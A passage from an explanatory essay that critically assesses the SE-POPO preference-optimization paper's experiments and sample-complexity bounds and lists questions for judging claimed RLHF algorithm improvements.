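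Chen and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs. On 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 73% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, much larger than the 0.32-point difference between SE-POPO and XPO. If the two win rates were independent, an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the 5% significance level would require about 300,000 prompts per model, though using the same prompts for both models lowers this number. Random variation between training runs would add further uncertainty.

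SE-POPO has a larger lead on AlpacaEval 2.0, at 1.9 points over XPO and 4.0 over DPO. But Chen and colleagues used AlpacaEval to choose the bonus size for XPO and SE-POPO from five candidates, and DPO has no bonus to tune. They also argue that public benchmarks offer little insight into an RLHF algorithm, because the judge differs from the one that labeled the training data. By that standard, the first row, which has the smallest differences, matters most.

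Longer responses may explain some of the lead over DPO. SE-POPO's responses are 4.5% longer than DPO's, and Chen and colleagues say that both exploration bonuses push the model towards longer responses. The length-controlled score is meant to correct for this, but they describe no correction for the first two rows. Length can't explain much of the difference between SE-POPO and XPO, because their responses are almost equally long.

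If the differences are real, SE-POPO's lead of 0.96 points is worth about a sixth of an iteration of DPO, whose win rate on held-out prompts rose by 5.8 points in its third iteration. That is a useful saving, but it gives no evidence of an exponential one, because measurements at a single reward range can't distinguish an exponential factor from a constant one. Testing for an exponential difference would require varying the reward range, for example with tasks where the best answer wins 75%, 95% and 99.9% of its comparisons with a typical one, and counting how many comparisons each algorithm needs to reach the same quality.

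#### The choice of sampler

Chen and colleagues ran a separate experiment that comes closer to the theory. They trained iterative DPO in two ways, drawing either both responses from the current policy or one from the current policy and one from the initial model. After the second iteration, the win rates against the initial model were almost equal, at 86.95% and 86.83%, but the average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. After the third, the win rates were 91.24% and 89.44%.

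For the third iteration, the table gives an average reward of −2.63 when both responses come from the current policy and −0.02 when one comes from the initial model. The two numbers appear to be swapped, since the text describes the opposite result and the main results also list −0.02 for ordinary iterative DPO. If so, the average reward rose by 3.3 in the third iteration when both responses came from the current policy and by 1.5 when one came from the initial model.

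This result fits the explanation that a good policy learns little from comparisons with a much worse one. It supports updating the sampler, as SE-POPO does. But the version that did better in this experiment is plain iterative DPO, which also updates its sampler and has no exploration bonus, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer SE-POPO to it.

### Should bounds guide the choice of algorithm?

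The argument that a team should choose algorithm A over B because of the bounds needs all of these premises:

1. A provably needs fewer comparisons than B on the hardest problems in some class.
2. The team's own problem belongs to that class.
3. It resembles the hardest problems in the class.
4. The advantage is large enough to appear with the amount of data the team can collect.
5. Comparisons are the main cost.
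6. The team can run A as the theorem describes it.

Even when the first premise is true, the others often fail. SE-POPO's theorem assumes that preferences are linear in known features. Li and Yan analyse bandits without prompts and leave problems with prompts to future work. On the third premise, the problems that are hard for online DPO have a reference policy that almost never gives the best response, but Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which pre-trained models cover good responses on tasks of interest. The fourth premise depends on constants, which order notation omits.

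The fifth premise depends on prices. If a human comparison costs \$0.50 and a generated response costs \$0.001, an algorithm that saves 10,000 comparisons saves \$5,000, which pays for 5 million extra responses. SpannerSampling's guarantee allows for far more extra responses than that. When a reward model supplies the labels, as in the SE-POPO experiments, each label takes only a little computation, so saving labels matters much less. The sixth premise failed in those experiments too.

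There is a good reply to these objections, which is that a proof can identify a cause of failure, and the cause may be present where the theorem's assumptions are not. Xie and colleagues prove such a result for online DPO, which explores only through the randomness of its own policy. In a problem with just two responses, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, online DPO falls short of the best regularized reward by at least 1/8 in every round up to

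$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

This is about 260 rounds for $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$. This happens because the reference policy rarely gives the better response, so the learner never sees it or finds out that it is better.

This explanation doesn't require two responses or Bradley–Terry preferences, but it does require that the learner can't infer from other responses that the rare one is good. A neural network sometimes can, because training on one kind of good answer may make related answers more likely. The cause may therefore be weaker in a language model than in the theorem. A team can check for it by sampling from the reference model. If none of 10,000 samples solves a problem, passive exploration will probably do poorly on that problem, whatever rate the bounds give. A team can also check for lopsided comparisons by measuring how often the current policy beats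 its sampler.

An algorithm-specific lower bound comes with a problem on which the algorithm fails and an explanation of why. A team can compare both with its own data before deciding what to test, which is a reason to pay more attention to lower-bound proofs than to the ranking of upper bounds. For the final choice between two algorithms that both run at scale, a careful experiment on the team's own prompts is better evidence than either kind of bound.

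### Questions to ask of a claimed improvement

The claims in the SE-POPO paper's abstract are typical. It calls the exponential dependence of all existing algorithms on the reward scale a "fundamental limitation", claims the first sample complexity polynomial in that scale, and says that experiments confirm SE-POPO's greater sample efficiency. The following questions, in this order, help to judge such an abstract.

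1. What does the bound count? The abstract mentions only "sample complexity". In the theorem, a sample is one labelled pair of responses.
2. What does success mean? The theorem requires a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best reward, without the KL penalty. XPO's theorem includes the penalty.
3. Is each bound an upper or a lower bound? The claim that existing algorithms scale exponentially rests on upper bounds and an informal argument. Li and Yan later proved lower bounds for particular sampling schemes, but not for all existing algorithms. The claim to have a polynomial guarantee needs only an upper bound, and the paper proves one.
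4. Do the bounds cover the same problems? The abstract doesn't mention that SE-POPO's theorem assumes linear preferences, which XPO's does not.
5. In which parameter is the new bound better, and from what value? It is better in the reward range, and against some exponentials only when the range is large.
6. Did the researchers train the algorithm they analysed? They trained a simplified version, with a fixed penalty and a different schedule.
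7. Did the experiment vary the quantity in the bound? It used one reward model and one set of training prompts, and did not vary the reward range.
8. Is the measured advantage larger than the noise? Without error bars or repeated runs, nobody can tell for the lead of 0.32 points over XPO.
9. Does the paper identify a cause of failure that others can check? It does: comparisons with a much weaker sampler provide little information. The sampler experiment supports this, and a team can use the finding without adopting SE-POPO.
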